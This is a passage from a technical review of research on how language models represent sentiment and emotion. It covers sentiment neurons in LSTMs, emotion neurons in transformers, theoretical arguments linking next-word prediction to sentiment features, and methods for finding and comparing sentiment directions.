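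Unlike Radford and colleagues, Donnelly and Roegiest concluded from the neuron's recurrence that it was an artefact of the network's architecture. The replications can't settle how much the architecture contributes, because all of them used similar networks trained on Amazon reviews. Some evidence comes from research on grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. They found that two "number units" did most of this tracking over long distances, so LSTMs can rely on very few units for a property unrelated to sentiment.

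Recurrence may also be a sign that a unit matters to the network. Dalvi and colleagues trained several translation networks separately and ranked the units in one by how closely their values matched those of any unit in the others. Removing the 50 units with the closest matches from that network, or 2.5% of its total, lowered its translations' BLEU score by 15 to 20 points. (BLEU compares a translation with human ones on a scale up to 100.) Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by about half a point. Removing the units that mattered most to a part-of-speech classifier did less damage than removing the ones that recurred. By analogy, the sentiment neuron's recurrence is better evidence that the network depends on it than its large weight in a classifier is, but nobody in these studies removed it to check.

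### Why an LSTM might favour single units

The LSTM's gates may explain why so much sentiment information ends up in one unit. At each step, the network multiplies every memory cell by its own forget gate. Suppose it stored sentiment equally across two cells, along the direction (0.71, 0.71), and the text so far has a sentiment score of 1, so the cells hold (0.71, 0.71). If the first gate is 1 and the second is 0.5, the cells become (0.71, 0.35). The sentiment score drops to 0.75, and a score of 0.25 appears along the perpendicular direction (0.71, −0.71), which may represent something else.

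To avoid this, the network would have to give both cells the same gate value at every byte. If it keeps sentiment in one cell, it has only one gate to control, and it can hold the tone of a paragraph there while clearing neighbouring cells after every word. Storing sentiment in a single unit is therefore convenient for an LSTM but not required, and other units can still carry the same information. None of the studies above tested this explanation by training a comparable network without gates.

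A transformer's residual stream has no such gates. Layers only add to it, and rotating vectors before adding them gives the same result as rotating their sum. The stream can therefore be rotated along with its weights without changing the model's behaviour. Element-wise gates break this symmetry because they multiply each coordinate by its own number, and doing that before a rotation generally gives a different result from doing it after.

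*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a "privileged basis". The residual stream has no privileged basis, except possibly through quirks of training, so there is little reason to look for a sentiment neuron in its coordinates. The intermediate values inside a transformer's MLPs, called MLP neurons, are better candidates because each passes separately through a nonlinear function.

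Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to detect more than 100 features in seven transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a few neurons, sometimes only one. In the early layers, many features were spread over combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to unrelated things. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to one broad property of the text, such as whether it was Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though this varied between features. Sentiment wasn't among the features they tested, but the tone of a passage is a similarly broad property.

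### Emotion neurons in transformers

Later neuron-level studies have mostly looked for specific emotions instead of overall sentiment. Most also used post-trained models, so they provide only indirect evidence about what a model learns from predicting text.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, searched two instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 70-billion-parameter sibling. They used almost 300,000 short dialogues written by another AI model, each meant to express one of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise). For each MLP neuron u, they calculated how often it was active on each emotion e and rescaled the six frequencies to shares p that add up to 1. They then computed the entropy

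H_u = −Σ_e p_{u,e} log p_{u,e}

A neuron that is active only on one emotion has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on all six has an entropy of about 1.79. Lee and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the smaller model, this gave between 1,070 neurons (for surprise) and 1,882 (for anger), so no emotion had just one neuron. Anger and disgust shared about 48% of their neurons, while happiness shared only 4–8% with each of them, which loosely resembles a division by sentiment.

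When the researchers set the disgust neurons in the smaller model to zero, its accuracy at recognising disgust fell from 96.11% to 37.22%. Zeroing the happiness neurons barely affected its accuracy on happiness, and zeroing the anger neurons slightly improved its accuracy on anger. In the larger model, zeroing the disgust neurons made almost no difference, but zeroing the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons can compensate for the loss for some emotions, much as the other LSTM units could replace the sentiment neuron in a classifier.

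The large effect on disgust may not be robust. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, used the same entropy method on the same 8-billion-parameter model, but with a different set of dialogues. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions. Accuracy for disgust rose by 3.5 points, where Lee and colleagues had found a drop of 59. Lee and colleagues also found that emotion neurons in this model were most active in the middle layers, whereas Zheng and colleagues found little activity in the first 25 of the 32 layers and a sharp increase after that.

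Zheng and colleagues also attribute the rises to other neurons compensating. Compensation could explain why accuracy doesn't fall, but it's a less natural explanation for an improvement. Removing the neurons may instead make the model more inclined to answer "anger" in general, which would raise its accuracy on angry dialogues even if it had become no better at telling anger from other emotions.

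They got more consistent drops in accuracy, of about 8 to 14 points, with a different procedure. They selected the 10% of neurons whose average activation differed most between the target emotion and other text, and weakened these neurons instead of switching them off. They tuned the procedure on separate development data, strengthening the intervention whenever accuracy didn't fall. This tuning made some drop likely, and the paper doesn't compare the drops with those from random neurons treated the same way.

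Part of the problem may be that low entropy shows only that a neuron is selective. A neuron could respond to nothing but disgust and still have hardly any effect on the model's answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, ranked neurons by their effect instead. They told Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reply with a particular emotion and used the resulting activations to find a direction v for that emotion in each layer. Each MLP neuron j writes to the residual stream along a fixed vector w_j, scaled by its current activation g_j, so its contribution to the emotion is

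g_j (w_j · v)

Zeroing the top two to four neurons in each of the 28 layers sharply reduced the total emotion score, and zeroing as many as 128 per layer reduced it only slightly more. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a few neurons per layer can account for much of the emotion representation. But the researchers measured the drop along the same directions they had used to choose the neurons, so part of it results from the method itself. The experiment also doesn't show how much emotion disappeared from the model's replies.

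Studies of models that process speech offer some support. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found in three such models that switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion and left recognition of the others largely intact.

Singh, De Clercq and Lefever asked in *Lost in Activations* (2026) whether the same units respond to an emotion in different languages. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a transformer pre-trained on text in 100 languages, on English sentences labelled with emotions, then compared its activations on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian text. The average activations for the same emotion were similar across languages, with correlations of 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian and 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive units responded consistently in all four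 languages, and 35% responded in only one. Activation for joy was spread over many units, while sadness produced a few sharp peaks.

This suggests that some emotions may be more concentrated than others, but the labels used in fine-tuning could have created that pattern. The units were also coordinates of a layer's output, where there is less reason to expect features to align with single units than inside a transformer's MLPs. The model was not very good at the task, scoring between 0.35 and 0.44 out of a perfect 1. Singh and colleagues did not switch any units off, so they could not tell whether the model's performance depended on the ones they identified.

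## Why would predicting text produce a representation of sentiment?

Radford and colleagues guessed that their network had formed a sentiment unit because sentiment helps predict the text of a review. A small calculation shows how much it could help, and later theoretical work has proved versions of the guess under certain assumptions. A more modest explanation is that words of praise tend to appear near other words of praise, so even a count of which words occur together would capture something like sentiment.

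### Sentiment as a hidden cause of words

A reviewer's opinion affects many of the words in the review. A model isn't given the opinion, but it can infer the opinion from earlier words and use it to predict later ones.

Suppose half of all reviews are positive and half are negative. At a certain point in a review, the next word is "great" with probability 0.20 if the review is positive and 0.02 if it is negative. For "awful" it is the other way round. The remaining 0.78 belongs to other words, which are equally likely in both kinds of review. A model that ignores sentiment can do no better than predict the average, 0.11 for each of the two words. A model that knows the review is positive has a lower penalty when "great" comes next and a higher one when "awful" does. On average it saves

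0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.11) + 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.11) ≈ 0.17 − 0.05 ≈ 0.12 bits

The saving is the same for negative reviews. In the terms of the previous section, 0.12 bits is the mutual information between sentiment and the next word.

Usually the model can only estimate the sentiment. If it is 80% sure that a review is positive, and is right 80% of the time in such cases, its best predictions are probabilities of 0.164 for "great" and 0.056 for "awful". This saves only 0.04 bits on average, a third of what the model would save if it knew the sentiment, so sharpening the estimate during training would reduce the loss further.

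The estimate is easy to compute. "Great" is ten times as likely in a positive review, so one earlier "great" at a similar point moves the odds that the review is positive from 1:1 to 10:1, and one "awful" moves them back. Each "great" therefore adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log odds, and each "awful" subtracts the same amount. If the words depend on one another only through sentiment, this running total contains all the information the earlier words give about the later ones. In that case, a model needs only a single number that rises with praise and falls with complaints, and the 2017 unit behaves much like that.

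The gain is small compared with a model's total penalty. If one word in twenty is a point like this, the gain is about 0.006 bits per word, or 0.001 bits per byte, while the 2017 network's total penalty was 1.12 bits per byte. Real opinions affect more than two words, so the gain for reviews is probably larger. But even a small gain can shape the weights if millions of reviews push them in the same direction.

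The argument also explains why the 2017 unit followed local tone. When a reviewer stops complaining about one restaurant and starts praising another, the tone of the current passage predicts the next word better than the review's overall verdict does.

The argument can't show that a network has to store sentiment as a separate quantity. A recurrent network has to carry some summary of the earlier words. A stored summary is also useful to a transformer, but less necessary, because a transformer can look back at words like "great" and "awful" directly.

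Wei, Xie and Ma expressed the idea of a hidden cause in general mathematical terms in *Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?*. They assumed that hidden variables generate the text, and that a classifier must recover some function of the posterior, meaning the probabilities of those variables given the text. In the example above, the posterior probability of a positive review after one "great" is 10/11. They also assumed that the property of interest depends on the hidden variables, which seems safe for reviews but less obvious for, say, news reports.

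### Sentiment classification as next-word prediction

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) observed in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that you can classify a film review by asking what would come after it. For example, you could compare the probabilities of ":)" and ":(", or add "This movie is" and compare "good" with "bad". A model with accurate next-word probabilities could therefore classify the review, whether or not it had inferred a hidden cause of the text.

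They call a classification task "natural" if a linear classifier can solve it using the true next-word probabilities. Let p*(w | s) be the true probability that word w follows text s. The classifier gives each word a weight v_w and computes the score

Σ_w v_w p*(w | s)

The task is natural to degree (τ, B) if some set of weights, each between −B and B, achieves an average classification loss of at most τ. In the invented example, a weight of B on "great" and −B on "awful" gives scores of 0.18B for positive reviews and −0.18B for negative ones. For the scores to be 1 and −1, B must be about 5.6. If both words were ten times rarer, B would have to be ten times larger to give the same scores.

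Now replace the true probabilities with those of a real model whose average prediction penalty is within ε of the lowest possible. The theorem guarantees that some linear classifier on the model's probabilities has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here γ measures how well the training text covers the task. If reviews of the kind in the test make up 1% of the training text, γ is 0.01. In the proof, a small ε limits how far, on average, the model's probabilities can be from the true ones. The limit on the weights then restricts how much those errors can change the score. Dividing by γ allows for the worst case, in which the model makes all its errors on those reviews.

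This makes precise the vague idea that better prediction brings better sentiment features, but the guarantee is very weak at realistic values. With B = 5.6 and γ = 0.01, keeping the added loss below 0.1 requires an ε of less than two millionths of a nat per word (a nat is the unit of the penalty when it uses natural logarithms). A model is very unlikely to be that close to the lowest possible penalty for English text, though nobody can check because nobody knows what that lowest penalty is. Models classify sentiment well anyway, so they must have some helpful property that the theorem leaves out.

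The theorem is also about the probabilities of tens of thousands of possible next words, whereas probes read activations. To connect the two, Saunshi and colleagues considered models that compute each word's probability from the final activation and a fixed vector for that word. They had to assume that the classifier's weights are a linear function of the word vectors, which is plausible if words with similar meanings have similar vectors. For a classifier that reads the activation directly, they needed a further assumption about the sum used to make the probabilities add up to 1. Even with these assumptions, the result is only that a probe can decode sentiment from the last layer.

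Whether sentiment is a natural task is an empirical question. In tests, a linear classifier sorted film-review sentences by sentiment fairly well using only GPT-2's probabilities for a few dozen chosen words. OpenAI's "very" test of the first GPT also inferred sentiment from the model's word probabilities.

A later theoretical paper, *Connecting Pre-trained Language Model and Downstream Task via Properties of Representation*, analysed a similar kind of model and found cases where a low prediction penalty doesn't lead to good performance on a classification task, even though the task depends on a simple function of the model's representation. Good prediction is therefore enough only when the task and the representation meet further conditions.

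### Why a direction?

The way a language model produces its output explains part of the linearity. The model's raw score for a word, called its logit, is the dot product of the final activation h with a fixed vector g for that word. The difference between the logits of two words is therefore

h · (g_great − g_awful)

and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the invented example, this has to be about 2.3 when the model knows that the review is positive and −2.3 when it knows that the review is negative. So the activation has to move along the vector g_great − g_awful as the sentiment changes. Any model of this type that predicts both words correctly has at least this linear trace of sentiment in its last layer.

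It is harder to explain why other pairs, such as "loved" and "hated", should use the same direction, since a model could in principle have a separate direction for each pair. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons why it might not. They assumed that text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as positive versus negative sentiment. They also assumed that the context determines the values of some concepts and leaves others open, and that the next word reveals the value of every one.

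One reason comes from the odds. Suppose that the odds between two words that differ only in sentiment depend on nothing else in the context. Then in every context that leaves sentiment open,

h · (g_great − g_awful) = h · (g_loved − g_hated)

The two difference vectors have the same dot product with every activation that such contexts produce, so any difference between them is orthogonal to all of those activations. The condition holds when the concepts are independent, but real concepts rarely are. For instance, people who write about toys may complain less than people who write about printers.

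The other reason is gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights. If the context determines a concept's value, words with the wrong value should have a probability of zero, which requires an infinitely large logit difference. Many directions would let the difference keep growing, but mathematicians have shown that on problems of this kind, gradient descent gradually turns toward the one that separates the two groups of contexts, one for each value of the concept, by the widest margin. Every word pair has to separate the same two groups, so all the difference vectors turn the same way. If training can also change the context activations, the difference between the two groups lines up with these vectors too.

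Jiang and colleagues checked this on simulated data with three to seven concepts. The average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. They also tested Llama 2, using pairs of sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The change in activation from French to Spanish lined up better with the matching word vectors than with those for unrelated concepts, though less closely than in the simulations. They didn't test sentiment in Llama 2.

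The second argument doesn't fit sentiment very well. A context that shows a ruler is a king can rule out "queen", but a bad review can still contain "great". In the invented example, the ideal logit difference is 2.3, so training doesn't push the difference toward infinity. The argument would apply only to contexts where a word of the wrong sentiment is almost impossible.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The proofs apply only to the last layer, but studies of sentiment find that probes and steering work best in the middle layers and get worse toward the end. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem. It also describes features that aren't simple directions. For example, some transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle and represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. A linear map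 can take a model from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive, and such maps tend to work when the training text often mentions the two things together. Words of praise and complaint are common, which may favour a linear representation of sentiment, but the survey doesn't cite a test of that.

A simpler reason to expect directions in the middle layers is that networks consist largely of linear operations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that these operations can handle a feature stored along a direction with little distortion. A later layer needs only a dot product to read it. Directions also suit the way evidence about sentiment accumulates. In the invented example, each word adds to or subtracts from a running total, and the residual stream is also a running total. Directions are therefore convenient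 but not inevitable, and the same paper calls the claim that transformers represent every feature linearly "almost certainly false".

### How much comes from word co-occurrence?

Before language models became dominant, researchers often represented words using methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. If these static vectors already have a sentiment direction, finding one in a language model is less surprising.

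The invented example shows how this could happen. Pick two of the points where "great" or "awful" might occur, both from the same review. The probability of finding "great" at both is 0.0202. If the two points were unrelated it would be 0.0121, so "great" accompanies itself about 1.7 times as often as chance predicts. "Great" followed by "awful" has a probability of 0.004, a third of what chance predicts. The logarithms of these ratios are:

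| | great | awful |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.51 | −1.11 |
| awful | −1.11 | 0.51 |

Several static methods in effect compress a large table of this kind into fewer dimensions. If we compress this one to a single dimension, "great" and "awful" get values of equal size and opposite sign. This dimension is a sentiment direction, and we get it by counting pairs of words, without using grammar or inferring anything about the reviewer.

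Real word counts give similar results. *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (Turney and Littman, 2003) scored words by how much more often they appeared near seven positive words, such as "excellent", than near seven negative ones, such as "nasty". The sign of the score matched the human label for 82.8% of 3,596 words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) found that GloVe vectors for flowers were closer than those for insects to the vectors for pleasant words. Radford and colleagues noted earlier evidence that small groups of word2vec dimensions were strongly associated with particular tasks.

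Static vectors don't always separate praise from complaint clearly. "Great" and "awful" fit into many of the same sentences, such as "The film was ...", so a method that uses only the nearest few words tends to give them similar vectors. The patterns found in static vectors can also depend heavily on the test. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe got 75% of word analogies right on its original test and under 30% on a larger one.

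If sentiment matches a direction in which unlabelled text varies a lot, very few labels are enough to find it. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this. Its model finds the main directions of variation in unlabelled data and fits a linear predictor to labelled data along those directions. With plenty of unlabelled data and few labels, keeping only the strongest directions worked best. This could help explain why 11 labelled sentences were enough for a fairly good classifier in 2017. However, the model is far simpler than a language model, and the benefit depends on the task matching the main directions.

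A static vector for "great" is the same in "great" and "not great", so co-occurrence can't explain how a model combines words. Comparing probes on early and late layers gives an estimate of how much context adds, since early layers have had less chance to combine words. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) made this comparison for four diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting it from left to right.

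| Model | Parameters | Layer 0 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| SEDD | 124 million | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| Dream | 7 billion | 88.5% | 98.2% |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 86.4% | 98.1% |

The earliest layer already contains most of the information a probe needs to classify sentiment. Using later layers helps little in the two small models, but in the two large ones it removes about six in seven of the probe's errors, which is hard to explain by word associations alone. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) also found sentiment easiest to detect in the middle layers of Llama models, which predict each token from the ones before it. However, specific emotions were easier to detect in early layers, so they may depend more on individual words.

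Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, found more support for the word-based view. Hollowell derived vectors for many emotions in six versions of Google's Gemma 2. A linear map fitted between two versions on some of the emotions also matched up the rest. Maps fitted only to vectors from the models' embedding tables, which hold one fixed vector per token, matched every remaining emotion correctly in all 30 pairings. So the similarity between models may come largely from how they represent emotion words before processing any context, rather than from a shared understanding of emotion.

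### What the training data contribute

If sentiment representations form because they help prediction, they should depend on the training text. The 2017 results fit this, since the features worked best on text that resembled the reviews the model was trained on. But models can learn sentiment from other text too. The first GPT learned a good deal about it from books. Novels are full of people who like and dislike things, and their attitudes affect what comes next. Models don't need post-training to learn sentiment either, as Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found emotion directions in base models too in *Emotions Where Art Thou*.

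These comparisons are loose because the models differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. A better test would be to train identical networks on collections of text that differ only in how much opinion they contain, but none of the studies here did this.

A similar result appeared in a model of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. In 2019, Alley and colleagues at Harvard introduced UniRep, a multiplicative LSTM like the 2017 network but with 1,900 units. They trained it to predict the next amino acid in about 24 million protein sequences, without giving it any information about the proteins' shapes. One of its units distinguished alpha helices from beta sheets, the two most common local structures in proteins.

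The prediction argument also applies to proteins. Some amino acids are more common in helices and others in sheets, so a network that keeps track of the local structure can predict the next amino acid better, just as keeping track of whether a review is positive or negative helps predict its text. UniRep therefore makes it less likely that the sentiment unit reflects something special about language or opinions. However, this comparison can't separate the effect of prediction from that of the architecture, because both networks have LSTM gates that may favour single units.

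### When the representation appears

Researchers can also test copies of a model saved during pretraining, called checkpoints. OpenAI's 2018 paper on GPT included an early version of this, repeating the "very" test and similar tests of other abilities as pretraining went on. Accuracy on sentiment rose steadily, although the model was never trained on labelled examples. The test uses the model's own predictions, so the knowledge can't have come from a probe. However, it doesn't show what form the representation took inside the model.

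In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The sentiment test used 210 pairs of sentences differing in one adjective, such as "excellent food" and "terrible food". Probes began to tell them apart after about 2,000 training steps, compared with 6,000 for grammatical errors. At 2,000 steps, the model had trained on about 4 billion tokens, or 0.2% of its total training data.

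That is very early, but the result may show only when the model's vectors for "excellent" and "terrible" become easy to separate. A comparison in the same study makes this likely. Probes could detect morally loaded words, as in "She betrayed the woman", after 1,000 steps. They took about 5,000 steps to succeed on sentences whose moral character depended on a combination of milder words, such as lying to "protect" someone or to "humiliate" them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the timing tracks how easily the answer can be identified from individual words. The study didn't include a similarly harder test for sentiment or check whether the sentiment probe worked on adjectives missing from its training examples.

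The earlier caution about probes and random weights also applies to using probes to date when a model learns something. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested checkpoints of Pythia, another family of open models, on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. A probe on the untrained network was already 92.8% accurate. On subject-verb agreement, probes reached high accuracy well before the model's own predictions improved. High probe accuracy early in training is therefore weak evidence that the model has started to use the information.

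Other evidence suggests that models learn about words first and more abstract properties later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked grammatical features in Pythia and found that detectors for particular tokens were replaced by detectors for whole categories, even after accuracy had levelled off. If sentiment develops in the same way, a direction that first records word associations could later reflect the tone of a passage. The co-occurrence and hidden-cause explanations would then be compatible, since each would describe a different stage of training.

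Models seem to become steerable much later. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li et al., 2025) looked for emotion directions in checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers added each direction to the activations while the model wrote, and ChatGPT rated the emotion in the result. Steering toward anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply, although the model could express anger when a prompt called for it well before then. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and responded less.

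This could mean a clean, usable direction forms long after the model has learned about an emotion. She and her colleagues found some support for that, because anger directions from the first half of training looked much like noise. But they used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, and a strength that suits the finished model may not suit an earlier one. They also briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogues before testing it, so the results don't come from text prediction alone.

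## How is a sentiment direction found in a transformer, and what does it track?

The sentiment neuron was a single coordinate of an LSTM. A transformer's residual stream gives no coordinate a special role, so researchers look for a sentiment direction instead. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched for one in base models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), repeats parts of the work on newer models.

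### A film review with two blanks

Tigges and colleagues wrote the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled both blanks with positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or with negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated". A model that tracks the sentiment should continue with a word like "great" after the positive words and "terrible" after the negative ones. To measure this, they subtracted the average logit of five negative continuations from that of five positive ones. They used eight verbs and 85 adjectives, and split the adjectives into 55 for finding the direction and 30 for testing it.

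A second template is a short story about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". This is harder because the model has to match each attitude to the right person. Tigges and colleagues used this template mainly to study how sentiment moves between tokens.

To find a direction, they recorded the residual stream at the adjective. These models can't use later tokens at any position, so up to that point the prompts differ only in the adjective. Each layer therefore gives 55 data points, one per adjective.

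Sentiment is harder to isolate in ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction accounted for 99.7% of the variation in activations for neutral comments in one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A method that looks for the main direction of variation would have found that direction, whatever it represents, and missed sentiment. The template avoids this problem by holding everything except sentiment constant.

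### Five methods

Tigges and colleagues found a direction in five ways. Write a for the activation at an adjective.

The difference of means is the average activation for positive adjectives minus the average for negative ones:

d = mean(a₊) − mean(a₋)

For logistic regression, the direction is the classifier's list of weights w, scaled to length one.

2-means clustering starts with two centres, assigns each activation to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The direction is the difference between the two final centres, c₁ − c₀.

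Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most. This is the unit vector d that maximizes

Σ ((a − mean(a)) · d)²

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction on the model's output. It pairs a positive prompt with a negative one and replaces the positive prompt's score on a candidate direction θ with the negative prompt's score:

a₊ → a₊ − (a₊ · θ)θ + (a₋ · θ)θ

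The rest of the model then runs as usual from the altered activation. Gradient descent adjusts θ to make the output favour negative words over positive ones as strongly as possible for positive prompts, and the reverse for negative prompts.

| Method | Uses sentiment labels | Uses the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | yes | no |
| Logistic regression | yes | no |
| 2-means clustering | no | no |
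| PCA | no | no |
| DAS | yes | yes |

Clustering and PCA depend more on human judgement than the table suggests. Someone still has to check which end of the direction is positive, and the researchers had already chosen the adjectives for their sentiment. They would also have found two clusters if they had chosen words for colours and shapes.

A small example shows when the methods disagree. Suppose two positive adjectives have the activations (1, 4) and (1, −4), and two negative ones have (−1, 4) and (−1, −4). The second coordinate might reflect how common the word is. The difference of means is (2, 0), so this method and logistic regression both pick out the first coordinate. PCA and clustering pick out the second, because the points are much further apart along it. If all four methods agree on real activations, sentiment must be a major way the adjectives differ.

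DAS can disagree for another reason. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, distinguish methods fitted to a model's activations from those fitted to the effect of an intervention. Let Δ be the difference between two activations and w the direction in which a small change would affect the output most. To a first approximation, swapping the scores on θ changes the output in proportion to

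(w · θ)(θ · Δ)

This is largest when θ lies halfway between w and Δ, so even with unlimited data, DAS may not find the direction along which positive and negative activations differ most.

### How well the methods agree

Tigges and colleagues compared the five directions by cosine similarity. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the results were:

| | Clustering | PCA | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
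|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Clustering | | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| PCA | | | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Difference of means | | | | 0.99 |

A random vector had a cosine similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. This is about what we would expect by chance, since two random directions in this model's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.03.

Tigges and colleagues concluded that the five directions are "noisy approximations" of one direction. That seems a fair reading for GPT-2 small, although a cosine of 0.73 is still an angle of 43 degrees. The methods also share some of their noise, because all five used the same adjectives and any quirk of those words would shift the directions the same way.

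The revised paper shows weaker agreement in some newer models. In Google's Gemma-2B, the directions found by clustering and logistic regression had a similarity of only 0.46. In StableLM-3B, those found by DAS and clustering had a similarity of 0.30, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Both values are far above chance, but directions that far apart are hard to call the same.

Agreement between sentiment directions can also depend on whether researchers remove variation that appears in neutral text. Khan and colleagues built a valence direction from comments labelled with emotions, subtracting the average of four unpleasant emotions from the average of four pleasant ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, its cosine similarity with the difference of means between positive and negative tweets was only 0.08. After they removed the dominant direction of neutral text from the emotion vectors, the similarity rose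 to 0.72. Activations vary so much along that dominant direction that even a slight imbalance between the pleasant and unpleasant averages there can outweigh the difference in sentiment.

### Scores on web text

A direction found with 55 adjectives might apply only to those adjectives, or only to film reviews. Tigges and colleagues therefore used the direction to score tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages resembling GPT-2's training data. They highlighted words such as "joy" and "misery", medical terms such as "remission" and "migraine", and names such as Walt Disney World and Bashar Assad. Few of these would appear in a list of evaluative adjectives, and the direction probably reflects the words that appear near them in the training text.

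For a more systematic check, the researchers divided the range of scores in GPT-2 small's first layer into 20 equal intervals and drew 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 labelled each token positive, neutral or negative, based on about 20 tokens of context. The labels were mostly negative at one end of the range and mostly positive at the other, with a wide neutral stretch between. The researchers gave GPT-4's labels only a cursory check by hand.

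They then treated the direction as a classifier, but only for the highest 0.1% and lowest 0.1% of scores. Its agreement with GPT-4 was 78% to 89%, depending on the method. The revised paper reports different figures and adds other models:

| Method | GPT-2 small, 2023 | GPT-2 small, 2024 | Gemma-2B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 78% | 86.4% | 92.8% | 77.7% |
| PCA | 81% | 82.2% | 81.1% | 68.1% |
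| Difference of means | 80% | 85.0% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| DAS | 86% | 80.8% | 92.9% | 83.6% |

The 2024 paper reports the same five figures for Pythia-2.8b as for GPT-2 small, so at least one of those sets is probably a mistake. The ranking of the methods also changed, with DAS second in GPT-2 small in 2023 and last in 2024.

This test would cover about two tokens in a text of 1,000. It shows that words with extreme scores usually have the sentiment the score indicates, but not how many positive and negative words have unremarkable scores. For most tokens, the score is hard to interpret. Neutral words have a wide range of scores, whereas we might expect them to cluster between mildly positive and mildly negative words if the direction carried only sentiment. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign of superposition, in which unrelated features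 also affect the score.

The test also used the first layer, where the model has combined little information across words. High agreement there mainly shows that the direction captures the sentiment of individual words, which static word vectors can do too.

### Verbs, adverbs and French

To test the direction on new words, Tigges and colleagues fitted two clusters to the training adjectives and checked whether other words fell into the right one. In GPT-2 small, every held-out adjective fell into the right cluster in layers 0 to 9, and every verb did in layers 1 to 11. The direction therefore captures something that the adjective "splendid" shares with the verb "admired", even though they appear in different places in the sentence.

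Adverbs were harder. The test sentence was "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination", followed by "The traveller felt very". Here the adverb describes how someone walks, and the reader has to infer a mood from it. These are the accuracies at selected layers:

| Layer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 47.4% |
| 6 | 84.2% | 68.4% |
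| 9 | 68.4% | 86.8% |
| 11 | 60.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 31.6% | 65.8% |

At layer 0, accuracy was no better than guessing in either model. It was highest around the middle layers (of 12 in GPT-2 small and 24 in GPT-2 medium). This suggests that the models connect adverbs with adjectives only after some processing, and that the shared direction is not just a property of the fixed word vectors.

The accuracies vary a lot from layer to layer, though. All the adverb accuracies are multiples of 1/38, so that test probably had 38 examples, and the adjective and verb tests appear to have had 12. Accuracy also depends on where the clustering test puts its cut-off, which is halfway between the two cluster centres. If adverbs as a group sit slightly to one side of the adjectives, most of them end up in the same cluster even when the direction separates positive from negative adverbs well. This could explain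 some of the sudden drops.

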